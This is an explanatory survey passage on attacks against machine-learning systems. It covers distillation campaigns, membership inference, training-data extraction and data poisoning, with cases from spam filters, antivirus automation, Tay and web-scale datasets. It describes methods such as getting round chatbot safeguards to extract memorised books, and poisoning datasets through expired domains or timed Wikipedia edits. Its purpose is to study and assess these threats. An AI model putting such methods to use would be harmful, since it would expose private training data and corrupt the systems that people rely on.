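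Deceiving a provider to gain access, or defeating a protection to obtain what the provider withholds, is a hostile act against a system in use and therefore an attack. Breaching the provider's terms is not enough, because the word would then cover the students who built Alpaca in 2023 as well as an operation with thousands of false identities. The July campaign, as OpenAI describes it, meets this test, and so do the campaigns that used fraudulent accounts, if Anthropic has described them correctly. These campaigns are also model extraction in the sense that researchers had predicted, although nobody has reported that any of them recovered a model's parameters.

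At least one American company has also trained a model on the output of a Chinese one. When Thinking Machines Lab launched its Inkling model in July 2026, it said that it had started the later stage of training with synthetic data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, Asia Times reports. Critics said this was what Washington was threatening to punish. But Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model under a permissive licence, so Thinking Machines could download it and had no need to deceive anyone. If Moonshot distilled Claude, as Anthropic alleges, some of what Inkling learned from Kimi may have come from Claude.

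## Membership inference and the recovery of training data

Distillers query a model to copy what it can do. An attacker with the same kind of access can also learn something about the model's training data.

A model usually does better on its own training examples than on new ones, because training reduces its error on those examples. A model with many parameters and few examples also learns accidental details of individual records, which researchers call overfitting. Suppose a hospital's model recommends a dose with 99% confidence for patients whose records it trained on, and about 80% for everyone else. Someone who has a man's medical record can submit it, see 99% confidence, and guess that he was one of the hospital's patients. If the hospital trained the model only on people with one disease, they can also guess that he has that disease.

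The best-known early attack of this kind involved DNA and no trained model.

### One person in a pool of DNA

Genetic studies of disease compare patients with healthy people at hundreds of thousands of positions where human DNA commonly differs by one letter. Researchers used to publish the totals for each group, such as the share of patients' DNA with an A at a given position, on the assumption that totals hide individuals. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, showed that they don't. The team was mainly interested in crime-scene samples that mix many people's DNA. For each position they calculated

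D = |Y − Pop| − |Y − M|

Y is the frequency of the letter in one person's DNA, which is 0, 0.5 or 1 because he has two copies of each position. Pop is its frequency in a comparison population, and M is its frequency in the pool. Suppose he has two As at a position where half the population's letters are A. If he is one of 50 people in the pool, he raises the pool's frequency from about 0.50 to 0.51, and D is 0.50 − 0.49 = 0.01. Chance can easily move the pool's frequency by 0.05, so a single position can't show whether he is in the pool. But over 500,000 positions, the chance differences mostly cancel while his small contributions add up. In laboratory mixtures, Homer and colleagues detected people who had supplied less than 0.1% of the DNA.

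The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) removed such totals from its public databases on 25 August 2008, four days before the paper came out, though researchers could still apply for access. NIH's *Modifications to Genome-Wide Association Studies (GWAS) Data Access* (2008) called the removals "preemptive actions". NIH (2008) wrote in a fact sheet that it was "unaware" of anyone using the technique against its data, and that an attacker would first need at least 10,000 positions of the target's DNA from another source. The attacker would then learn only which group the person belonged to, though in a study of a disease this can reveal the person's diagnosis.

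Ten years later, NIH restored open access to the totals for most of its studies but kept extra protection for some, such as those of isolated populations or stigmatising traits. Green (2018), then director of NIH's genome institute, co-wrote a post, *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers*, which reported no known case of anyone being matched to a study this way outside research on the method. In December 2025, NIH proposed new rules for research data that list these totals as an example of data that typically should not need access controls (NIH, 2025).

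The lack of cases is only moderate evidence that nobody tried, because anyone who had downloaded the totals could run the comparison on their own computer without any victim noticing. NIH's restriction doesn't explain the lack of cases, because journals and other public databases kept publishing similar totals throughout the decade.

### Shadow models

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, applied the attack to machine learning. They used Google's and Amazon's commercial services to train models on 10,000 shopping records each, then tried to work out from the models' outputs which records had been in the training data. To do this, they trained "shadow models" that imitated the target. They knew which records each shadow model had been trained on, so they could train another model to distinguish outputs for those records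 from outputs for others.

This attack was right 94% of the time against Google's model and 74% against Amazon's, where guessing would be right half the time. On records of hospital stays in Texas, it was right more than 70% of the time. These were demonstrations, because the researchers supplied all the data themselves. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) nearly matched that accuracy with a far simpler test, which flags any record on which the model's error is unusually small.

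### Why 94% can mean very little

Accuracy is a poor measure of a membership test because it mixes two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members, the records that were in the training data, that the test flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it flags. How far to trust a flag also depends on p, the share of members among the candidates:

share of flags that are right = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

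Take a cautious test that flags 1% of members and 0.1% of non-members, and apply it to a million people.

| Members among the million | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 (half) | 5,000 | 500 | 91% |
| 100,000 (one in ten) | 1,000 | 900 | 53% |
| 10,000 (one in a hundred) | 100 | 990 | 9% |
| 1,000 (one in a thousand) | 10 | 999 | 1% |

The test is the same in every row. Most experiments use the conditions in the top row, but an insurer checking its customers against one clinic's model would face conditions closer to those at the bottom.

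The formula comes from *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026), which also calculates how often older attacks flagged members and non-members. Shokri's attack on the hospital data flagged 86% of members but also about 39% of non-members. If one candidate in ten had been a member, only about 20% of the records it flagged would have been members.

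Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, argued that researchers should report how many members a test catches at a very low false positive rate. They compare two hypothetical attacks with the same accuracy. One harms people because it identifies 0.1% of users with certainty, though it guesses about the rest. The other harms no one because it is right only 50.05% of the time about each user.

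They then built a stronger test, LiRA. For each record, the attacker trains many shadow models, half of them with the record and half without, and checks which half the target's confidence resembles more:

Λ = p(confidence | record in training) / p(confidence | record not in training)

The LiRA test allows for some records being easy for any model, even one that was not trained on them. On a standard collection of small photographs, LiRA identified 8.4% of the training records at a false positive rate of 0.1%, while the simple error test identified practically none. Their ordinary accuracies were much closer, at 63.8% for LiRA and 59.4% for the error test.

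If one candidate in a thousand is a member, even LiRA's flags at that setting would be right only 8% of the time. At its strictest reported setting, LiRA caught 2.2% of members and flagged 0.001% of non-members, so 69% of its flags would be right. But the attacker has to set the threshold for that false positive rate without knowing which records are members. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) found in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* that attackers who set the threshold from their own shadow models often miss the intended rate. If the real rate were 0.01% instead of 0.001%, the 69% would fall to 18%. They also found that ordinary measures against overfitting weakened LiRA further, and that repeated runs at very low false positive rates flagged rather different records.

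Jebreel and colleagues set four conditions for an effective attack: the model must not be overfitted, it must be good enough to deploy, at least 95% of the candidates flagged as members must be members when one candidate in ten is, and the attack must not need too much computation. None of the 13 attacks they reviewed met all four. The last condition seems too strict for small models. They say LiRA needs too much computation in most realistic scenarios because it uses up to 256 shadow models, but Carlini and colleagues could train one of their photograph models in six minutes, so 256 would take about 26 hours. The objection is fair for large language models, since training even one copy can cost millions of dollars.

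They also describe a paradox. If the training data covers a whole population, everyone already knows who is in it. If it doesn't, an attacker who knows only a few facts about a person can't be sure that a matching record belongs to that person. This is a good argument that an attacker can't reliably infer an unknown detail from a record, but it is weaker in the case of the hospital that trained only on people with one disease. A reliable match on a complete record would reveal the diagnosis even if the hospital treated a small fraction of all patients. In practice, though, an attacker who holds a patient's complete record probably knows the diagnosis already.

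### The limit set by differential privacy

Differential privacy is a way of training that puts a mathematical limit on what anyone can learn about a single record. It requires that, for any one record and any possible outcome,

P(outcome with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without it) + δ

The number ε ("epsilon") sets the strength of the protection, with smaller values protecting more, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. One possible outcome is that a membership test flags the record. The probability of that with the record in training is the test's true positive rate, and the probability without it is the false positive rate, so

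true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

If a model is trained with differential privacy at ε = 1 and a negligible δ, a test that flags 0.1% of non-members can catch at most 0.27% of members. If half the candidates are members, at most 73% of those it flags can be members. The limit on members caught is e^ε times the false positive rate, and it applies to every test, including ones not yet invented. At ε = 8, however, the limit for the same false positive rate is nearly 300%, so it doesn't constrain the test.

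Developers usually achieve differential privacy by capping the influence of each example on each training step and adding random noise. This takes more computing and makes the model less accurate, and Jebreel and Sánchez note that the loss of accuracy has restricted the use of differential privacy in practice. They count only an ε of 1 or less as meaningful protection. The guarantee also weakens for a person whose data appears in many records.

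### Language models

Large language models should be harder targets, because developers train them on very large collections of text and often show them each document only about once. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) ran five tests on models of up to 12 billion parameters. Their main measure, AUC, is the chance that a test scores a random member of the training data above a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5. No test reached an AUC above 0.6 except on computer code.

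Duan and colleagues also explained why earlier papers had reported better results. Those papers had taken members from before a model's training cutoff and non-members from after it, so a test could do well by distinguishing old text from new. Other researchers later beat several published attacks with classifiers that did not use the model. The distinction between members and non-members is also blurred for text. In Duan and colleagues' data, on average about a third of the seven-word sequences in Wikipedia articles outside the training data also appeared in it.

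The 2024 tests were weak, which left open whether a strong test would succeed. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters to run LiRA properly. LiRA clearly beat guessing, but with normal training its AUC never reached 0.7, and on the largest model it was 0.553. Repetition helped the attacker. Training a small model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

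In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) ran 18 less computationally demanding tests on models of up to 32 billion parameters, using carefully matched members and non-members. The best tests averaged an AUC of 0.68. One of these compares the model's error on a text with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink the text. Its AUC rose from 0.63 on the smallest model to 0.70 at 13 billion parameters and 0.72 at 32 billion, so larger models seem to leak somewhat more, but the increase is levelling off. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the two groups, the AUC of some tests moved by as much as 0.42.

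Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) ran the cleanest experiment, reported in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They used OLMo 2 1B, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has published the training data and the order in which it was used. They prepared 7,814 pairs of similar documents, randomly chose one document from each pair, and repeated a late stage of the training with the chosen documents inserted. The control was the institute's original model, which was trained on otherwise the same data.

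No real attacker has such a twin. Even with this advantage, the standard comparison caught only 3.8% of documents that the model had seen once, at a false positive rate of 1%. If one candidate document in a hundred were a member, fewer than 4% of the flagged documents would be members. A refined score with a separate threshold for each type of document caught 31.4%. Repetition again made a large difference, and the test began to catch most members somewhere between four and eight exposures.

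Testing many documents together is much easier than testing one. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, had argued that membership inference works on language models only this way. Banaei and colleagues needed 13 matched pairs to detect training on a collection 80% of the time, with a 5% false alarm rate. An attacker who had only the published model from before the final stage would need 87 pairs. Testing a collection is useful to a publisher with a large archive, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a model was trained on a single patient's record.

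### No known attacker

There is no public case of an insurer, employer, blackmailer or anyone else using membership inference for hostile purposes, either against a trained model or against pooled genetic data. Researchers have demonstrated the attack for almost two decades, and standards bodies list it as a threat.

Membership inference is so hard to notice that a lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that it is rare, but the experiments also give some reason to believe so. When few of the records tested were in the training data, most of those the attack flags were not. The attacker must already have the record he is testing, and the tests on language models generally need the probability of each token, which many chatbots don't show.

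### Audits and authors

Most people who use membership inference are developers and researchers checking their own models. Carlini and colleagues call it by far the most common technique for auditing privacy, and *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing* (2025) credits Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea with establishing this use in 2020. Unlike an attacker, an auditor knows which records were in the training data, and so can measure the true-positive and false-positive rates directly, and can have more models trained if needed.

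An audit can reveal a leak but can't rule one out, since a better test may find what the last one missed. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) reports a test that improves the true positive rate by over 25% when false positives must be rare. Jebreel and colleagues worry instead that developers who treat these tests as the measure of privacy will add too much noise, making a medical model worse to guard against an unlikely threat. That concern is reasonable, but it bears on how much protection to add, and developers still need a way to find out whether the model leaks.

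Authors and publishers use the tests to try to show that a company trained on their books when it keeps its training records closed. In 2025 Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss, in *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, tested OpenAI's models on 34 books from O'Reilly Media, a technical publisher founded by Tim O'Reilly, one of the three. They asked the models to pick the original wording of a passage from a set that included paraphrases. GPT-4o's results gave an AUC of 0.82 for passages behind the publisher's paywall, and the researchers concluded that OpenAI had probably trained the model on paywalled O'Reilly books.

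For non-members, the researchers used books published after the model's training cutoff, the same kind of comparison that had misled earlier studies. They tried to allow for this by testing a smaller OpenAI model with the same cutoff, which did no better than guessing. This check only partly addresses the problem, because a small model might miss differences between old and new books that a large one detects.

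Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) make the general objection in the title of their paper, *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. To use a positive test result as proof that a company trained on a book, the book's author must show that the test would rarely flag the book if the company had not used it. This requires versions of the same model trained without the book, which only the company could make. Other books are a poor substitute, because they differ from the author's book in age, subject and how often people quote them online.

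In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, adding scientific papers to a model's training data also made the model better at predicting similar papers it had never seen. This improvement was larger than the extra benefit a paper got from being in the training data itself. An author who directly compared the models with and without the added papers could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the researchers had trained on an excluded paper.

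Before publishing a text, a publisher can write several versions of a harmless sentence, choose one at random to put online, and later check whether a model ranks that version as more probable than the others. A model that wasn't trained on the published version is no more likely to rank it highest than any other, so the publisher can calculate the chance of a false alarm. This method doesn't work for books already in print. In the American cases against Anthropic and Meta, the authors' lawyers didn't need a statistical test, because the companies' own records and statements established which collections of books they had used.

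### Getting the text itself

Another way to show that a model was trained on a book is to make the model reproduce it. Membership inference requires a complete record, but this attack, called training-data extraction, sometimes needs only a few opening words. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between a text's vulnerability to one attack and its vulnerability to the other, so a weak membership inference result doesn't mean that a model won't reproduce its training data.

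In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) generated 600,000 pieces of text with OpenAI's GPT-2. They used membership tests to select 1,800 that looked memorised, and confirmed that 604 of these came from the training data. One contained a person's name, address, telephone number and email address. The study revealed no secrets, since the data came from public web pages and OpenAI staff took part, but it showed that a model can repeat personal details word for word.

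ChatGPT seemed safer because OpenAI had trained it to converse rather than simply continue a text. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found a kind of request that made it drop this behaviour. For about $200, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages, some containing personal information, and confirmed them against a large collection of web text. They told OpenAI about the weakness and waited 90 days before publishing. Both studies were demonstrations, and there is no public case of a criminal using extraction to get private data out of a model. An attacker can't easily choose whose details come out, and the details recovered in these studies were already on the web.

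Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, had memorised some famous books almost entirely but little of most others. *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the first Harry Potter novel each of four commercial models returned in long, nearly exact stretches.

| Model | Share of the novel recovered | Did the researchers have to get round its safeguards? |
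|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes, and it then refused to continue |

These models are now old, and a reader who wanted a free copy of the novel could find one much more easily elsewhere. The result matters as evidence that the text was in the training data, though it may have come from somebody else's copy. Coincidence can explain why a model produces one familiar sentence but not most of a novel, so extraction avoids the objection that Zhang and colleagues raise against statistical tests.

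GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, used this kind of evidence against OpenAI, submitting the lyrics of nine well-known German songs that ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple requests. OpenAI argued that its models don't store particular texts and that users are responsible for what they ask for. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA. It held that the lyrics were too long and complex to match by chance, and that both the memorised lyrics in the model and the copies in its answers infringed copyright. The judgment was still open to appeal. A week earlier, in a case brought by Getty Images, the High Court in London had ruled that the image model Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy, because it didn't store the photographs it was trained on.

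A failure to extract a text from a model is weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on it. When a group of authors sued Meta, the company's expert could extract no more than about 50 words of any plaintiff's book from Llama, although Meta had trained the model on those books.

When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023, it attached 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing long parts of its articles. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had paid someone to "hack" its products and had needed tens of thousands of attempts. The *Times* answered that it had only used the product to look for evidence of copying. This is the closest recorded case to a hostile extraction of training data. It certainly happened, we know who did it, and it gave the newspaper evidence for court. If the newspaper's side bypassed a safeguard, as OpenAI alleged, it was an attack in the same sense as the distillation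 campaigns. But the *Times* was recovering its own articles, whereas researchers had predicted that attackers would take other people's secrets. GEMA's simple requests don't count as an attack, because they didn't bypass any safeguard.

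## Poisoning of systems that learn from their users

Many online services get new training data from their users every day. An email provider learns from the messages people move into or out of the spam folder, a shop learns from ratings, and an antivirus company learns from the suspicious files people send in. A post on the blog of Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, described the problem with such spam filters: "they're trained by the bad guys".

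An attacker can poison a system that learns from its users by submitting material as any other user would, without breaking into anything. The service then trains the next version of its model on that material. This is easy if anyone can submit, the service retrains often enough for the effect to show within days, and nobody reviews most submissions.

Poisoning is also easier because few honest users correct a model. Suppose a mail service has a million users, and in a given week one in a thousand of them moves a message out of the spam folder. That makes 1,000 honest corrections. A spammer with 1,000 accounts who makes ten false corrections from each adds 10,000, or 91% of the week's total, with only 0.1% of the accounts.

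The attacker must also get his material labeled the way he wants. Users label material themselves when they rate it or mark a message as "not spam". When they submit a suspicious file, the antivirus company's software labels it, so the attacker must first get that software to mislabel the file.

### A ruined spam filter

In their 2008 attack on SpamBayes, Nelson and colleagues did not let the attacker choose labels. He could only send emails, and the filter learned from all of them as spam. Leaving aside some smoothing, SpamBayes scored each word w as

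score(w) = s / (s + h)

where s is the share of spam messages that contain the word and h is the share of honest messages that do. Suppose the filter has learned from 5,000 messages of each kind, and "plumbing" appears in 20 honest ones and one spam. Its score is about 0.05, which marks it as an honest word. If 101 attack emails also contain it, the score rises to 0.83. The attack emails contained tens of thousands of ordinary words, so they did this to much of the language at once. When they made up 1% of 10,000 training messages, the filter misclassified 36% of honest mail.

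The figure of 1% understates the attack's size, because each attack email was very long. When attack emails made up 2% of the messages, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the other mail combined, or about 86% of the words in the training data.

Nelson and colleagues also tested an attack on a single expected email, which a contractor might use to keep a rival's bid from reaching a customer. An attacker who could guess 30% of the words in that email changed the filter's classification of it in 60% of the trials. The researchers proposed a defence that measures how each new message affects the filter before the filter learns from it. In a small test, this defence detected every email from the broad attack but could not detect those from the targeted one.

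Spammers seem to have had little interest in the attack. Mason (2008) pointed out in *interesting paper*, a message to the SpamBayes mailing list, that it closely resembled one published in 2004, and that he had not seen spammers use the earlier attack in the four years since.

People in the industry had long disagreed about whether poisoning a Bayesian spam filter was practical. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, noticed that the companies warning about it sold other kinds of filter, while those dismissing it sold or had designed Bayesian ones. He tried his own poisoning method and needed 341,700 extra messages to get 101 spam emails through, or about 3,400 for each. He concluded that poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable".

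A spammer also has little to gain from ruining a filter. If the victim switches it off, every other spammer's mail gets through too, although only the attacker did the work.

### False "not spam" reports

Spammers did attack the training of Gmail's filter, but by a different method. Bursztein (2018), a Google researcher, wrote in the overview *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

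Nelson and colleagues mentioned that an attacker who could get his mail labelled as legitimate might get spam into people's inboxes, but they did not test this. They assumed that the victim labels his own mail. On a free service like Gmail, however, a spammer can open accounts, send himself spam and label it however he likes. This also serves him better than the 2008 attack, because he can train the filter to accept his own messages without helping his competitors.

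The reports were attempts at data poisoning in the strict sense, but the only source for the incident is Bursztein, who published a chart of the attempts without the underlying data. He did not name the groups or report whether any more spam got through. The groups may have kept trying because the method sometimes worked, or only because trying took very little effort.

He recommends limiting how much any one user can contribute to the training data, comparing each new model with the previous one, and testing it on a fixed set of examples before release. In the invented mail service above, a limit of one correction per account would cut the spammer's share from 91% to 50%. The limit isn't enough by itself, because 50% is still far too much and the spammer could buy more accounts on the black market.

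Bursztein's other example of poisoning is from 2017, when users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in Google's and Apple's app stores. The ratings were public and plainly hostile, so the incident is well confirmed. But averaging star ratings is simple arithmetic, so they poisoned a model only if one of the stores was using them to train a model that ranks apps. Bursztein doesn't say whether either store was.

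### Printers mistaken for malware

On 7 March 2013, Microsoft's antivirus software began to flag a Brother printer installer, an Epson program and a file utility as malware. *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* (Jia and Batchelder, 2013) reports that the mistake affected hundreds of thousands of customers and that Microsoft took up to eight hours to correct it. Microsoft staff then discovered that somebody had fed the company's automated systems hundreds of altered files the day before. The files were harmless but contained fragments of the patterns that antivirus programs use to recognise malware. The systems classified them as malicious and then blocked genuine files that resembled them.

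The attack continued after the repair. In an October talk, *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks*, Batchelder and Jia (2013) counted about 300 altered files up to 12 April and about 2,000 more from the end of that month. Microsoft began to screen for such files, tightened how its software matched them, and asked the companies it exchanged samples with to state where each sample came from.

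It is unclear whether the attacker meant to disable anyone's printer. Batchelder and Jia assumed that the first files were a test of how Microsoft's automation worked, in which case the damage may have been an accident. They searched three months of records for signs that somebody had deliberately used the weakness to cause harm, and found six suspicious events but nothing conclusive.

Other antivirus companies had similar trouble. Avast found many doctored network drivers, and AVG's former technology chief told Reuters that waves of bad samples had arrived about four times a year for four years. Kaspersky Lab said somebody had manipulated its software in November 2012 into blocking files from Tencent, Mail.ru and the games service Steam. This is a confirmed incident because several companies described attacks on their own systems.

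Whether the attack on Microsoft's system was data poisoning depends on what counts as a model. The system generated detection rules from samples, and Batchelder and Jia never described it as machine learning. However, Nelson and colleagues classed attacks on automatic rule generators with their own attack on SpamBayes. They also predicted this kind of result, in which a security product blocks harmless things because an attacker has made similar things look malicious. The attack did more measurable harm than any other case in which outsiders fed bad data to a system.

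Nobody has identified the attacker. Batchelder told his staff not to try, because he thought the industry's habit of trusting other companies' samples mattered more.

### The accusation against Kaspersky

In August 2015, Reuters reported that two former employees of Kaspersky Lab, the Russian antivirus company, had accused it of tricking Microsoft, AVG, Avast and other rivals into blocking harmless files. They said this had gone on for more than ten years, mostly between 2009 and 2013. According to them, researchers spent weeks or months at a time working out how to fool a competitor's software, then sent doctored files anonymously to VirusTotal, which passes samples on to antivirus companies. They said the company's co-founder, Eugene Kaspersky, had ordered some of the attacks because he felt that smaller companies were copying his product.

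Kaspersky Lab (2015) called the accusations "meritless and simply false" and said it had been a victim of the same kind of attack. When Reuters asked about some emails two weeks later, Kaspersky Lab replied that they might not be genuine.

Kaspersky Lab does admit to one experiment, which it ran and made public in 2010. It uploaded harmless files to VirusTotal and labelled them as malicious. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 other companies were also flagging them. Reuters reports ten files and Kaspersky Lab reports 20, perhaps because the company put the false label on only half of them. The experiment was a demonstration of how far a single false label could spread when companies copied one another's verdicts.

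Boris Sharov, chief executive of the rival company Dr.Web, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that his company had run a similar test. It sent slightly altered clean files to a testing laboratory and explained that they were clean. Seven antivirus products flagged them anyway, and a week later about half of all products did. Sharov doubted the accusation against Kaspersky, arguing that a company that analyses every file itself can't be fooled this way. But that only explains which companies were vulnerable, not who attacked them.

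The attacks are confirmed, but the claim that Kaspersky took part in them is unproven and comes from two anonymous former employees. The dates support it slightly, since AVG received its last wave of bad samples in early 2013, at the end of the period in which the former employees said the sabotage had peaked. But antivirus companies had discussed the attacks at a private meeting in Berlin in October 2013, so many people in the industry could have known the dates by 2015. The former employees gave no detailed account of any particular attack, and Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer incident. Avast's chief operating officer had suspected malware writers who "wanted to have some fun".

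### Broken copies of ransomware

AVID's *VirusTotal Poisoning* (2023), an entry in a public database of AI vulnerabilities, describes another case involving VirusTotal, which the security company McAfee reported. McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files and demands payment. Somebody had used a program to generate many variants of a single file, and many of them had reached VirusTotal within a short time. Some of the variants could not run, but scanners still assigned them to the same family.

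This incident has only one source, and it is doubtful that it was poisoning. The labels were not clearly wrong, since a broken copy of a ransomware program is still a copy of it. If an antivirus company trained a model on the variants, the model may have learned to recognise useless files, but AVID's entry lists no model that performed worse. The uploader may have wanted to poison a model, or only to find out which variants the scanners would recognise.

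### How much did Tay learn?

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24, on Twitter in March 2016. Users soon got it to post racist and other abusive messages. Microsoft suspended it within 16 hours, after it had posted more than 96,000 tweets, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. In an apology quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Trust* (2025), the Microsoft executive Peter Lee blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people". This is a confirmed incident, because the tweets were public and Microsoft acknowledged the attack. The attack had a substantial effect, since it led Microsoft to take the product offline.

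It is hard to say how far the Tay incident was data poisoning. Tay had a "repeat after me" function, which MITRE describes as a command that made it repeat anything a user said. A tweet produced this way is not evidence of what Tay had learned, because the user wrote the words. Those words would be poisoning if they also entered Tay's training data and changed its later conversations.

According to MITRE's catalogue of attacks, users' abuse skewed Tay's data, and Tay then repeated abusive language unprompted to innocent people. MITRE's older *Case Studies Page* also attributed Tay's abuse to poisoned training data, but did not mention the repeat function. In the days after the incident, PCWorld reported that Lee had not explained how the attack worked, though many people believed that Tay both repeated the phrases and learned them. MITRE's account matches this belief, but Lee's apology doesn't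 confirm it.

Lee wrote that Microsoft expected "the AI to get better and better" through contact with more people. This suggests that Tay was meant to learn from its users at some point, but not that it retrained during its 16 hours online. An abusive reply that nobody had asked for could also have come from the text Microsoft used to build Tay, or from Tay matching the tone of the conversation. Separating these causes would require Microsoft's logs and a copy of the model from before the launch.

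Poisoning is therefore a plausible explanation for some of the tweets, and repetition on request is the certain explanation for others.

### Sabotage from inside

Employees and contractors can interfere with training far more easily than outsiders. In August 2024, ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, dismissed an intern for "maliciously interfering" with the training of a model. Three months later it sued him in Beijing for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology. It alleged that he had tampered with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how the company allocated resources, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024).

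Early reports put the damage far higher. The headline of *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (Rogelberg, 2024) gave a figure of $10 million. According to *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses* (Chen), ByteDance called such reports exaggerated and said the intern had disrupted one research project but no commercial ones. A company has good reason to play down its losses in public, but not when it claims damages in court, where ByteDance asked for about a ninth of the reported sum.

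The accusation comes from ByteDance alone. The intern allegedly changed the model's training code, not its training data, so this isn't data poisoning.

A respondent to Grosse and colleagues' survey of practitioners reported something closer to poisoning. The respondent wrote that employees who labeled training data at a partner company felt threatened by automation and "either stall or sabotage the labeling effort". Deliberately mislabeling data is poisoning in the strict sense, but stalling is not, because it only leaves the model with fewer examples. The respondent said this harmed the models but gave no company, date or measurement, so this too is a single-source incident. Another respondent mentioned only "ML systems being retrained to provide false outputs", which is too vague to classify.

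Practitioners who thought poisoning was irrelevant to their work most often said that nobody outside their organisation could reach the training data. Some also relied on people to check it. Neither precaution helps if the people who label or check the data are poisoning it.

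## Poisoning of datasets collected from the web

Spammers who reported their own mail as "not spam" were customers of the service they were poisoning. Developers train large language and image models on billions of web pages and pictures whose owners have never dealt with them. Anyone with a website can therefore contribute to a future model's training data, though nobody outside the company can be sure that a given page will be included.

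### From web page to training data

A web-scale dataset starts with a crawler, a program that downloads pages and follows the links on them to find more. Common Crawl, a public web archive, releases a new crawl roughly every month, and many developers build their datasets from these crawls. They extract the main text of each page, keep the languages they want, apply rules that remove junk, and delete near-duplicates.

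Image datasets often contain web addresses instead of pictures. LAION-5B, for example, is a list of five billion addresses, each with a caption. Its makers don't distribute the pictures because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, so users have to download them from the original websites, perhaps years after the makers collected the addresses. By then a photographer may have replaced a picture with a larger version, or stopped paying for the website. The list still pairs the address with its original caption, such as "our new puppy", but the address may now belong to somebody else.

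### What sixty dollars could have bought

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) described two weaknesses in this system in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. In hundreds of earlier papers, researchers had assumed that an attacker could change the training data and studied the effects. Carlini and colleagues asked whether an attacker could actually do so.

The first weakness is the delay between when a dataset lists an image's address and when someone downloads the image. If the domain's registration expires in between, whoever buys the domain controls what appears at that address. Carlini and colleagues calculated that in 2023, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images.

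| Dataset | Released | Images | Share on lapsed domains | Share for $1,000 (at least) | Images for $1,000 (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (faces) | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 190 |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 200,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 750,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 230,000 |

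The oldest datasets had the largest share of images on expired domains, but an attacker could buy control of far more images in the newer datasets for the same money. COYO-700M was already vulnerable on the day it was released, because collecting it had taken nearly a year and some of the domains had expired in the meantime.

To measure the possible damage, the researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model on it. The model gave a chosen image the wrong label in 60% of trials. In a similar test, a safety filter misclassified a chosen image as indecent more than 90% of the time. The researchers also bought some of the lapsed domains, answered every request with an error message, and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

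The second weakness affects datasets that copy a changing website at set times. Wikipedia doesn't allow crawlers on its live site and publishes regular copies instead. Volunteers undo much of the vandalism within minutes, but a published copy keeps any that is present when the page is copied. Outsiders could predict that moment fairly well. Carlini and colleagues estimated that well-timed edits could have reached 6.5% of the articles in an English copy and a median of 8.2% for other languages. They made no edits to check this, and they expected Wikipedia's blocks and limits on editing to keep a real attacker well below these figures.

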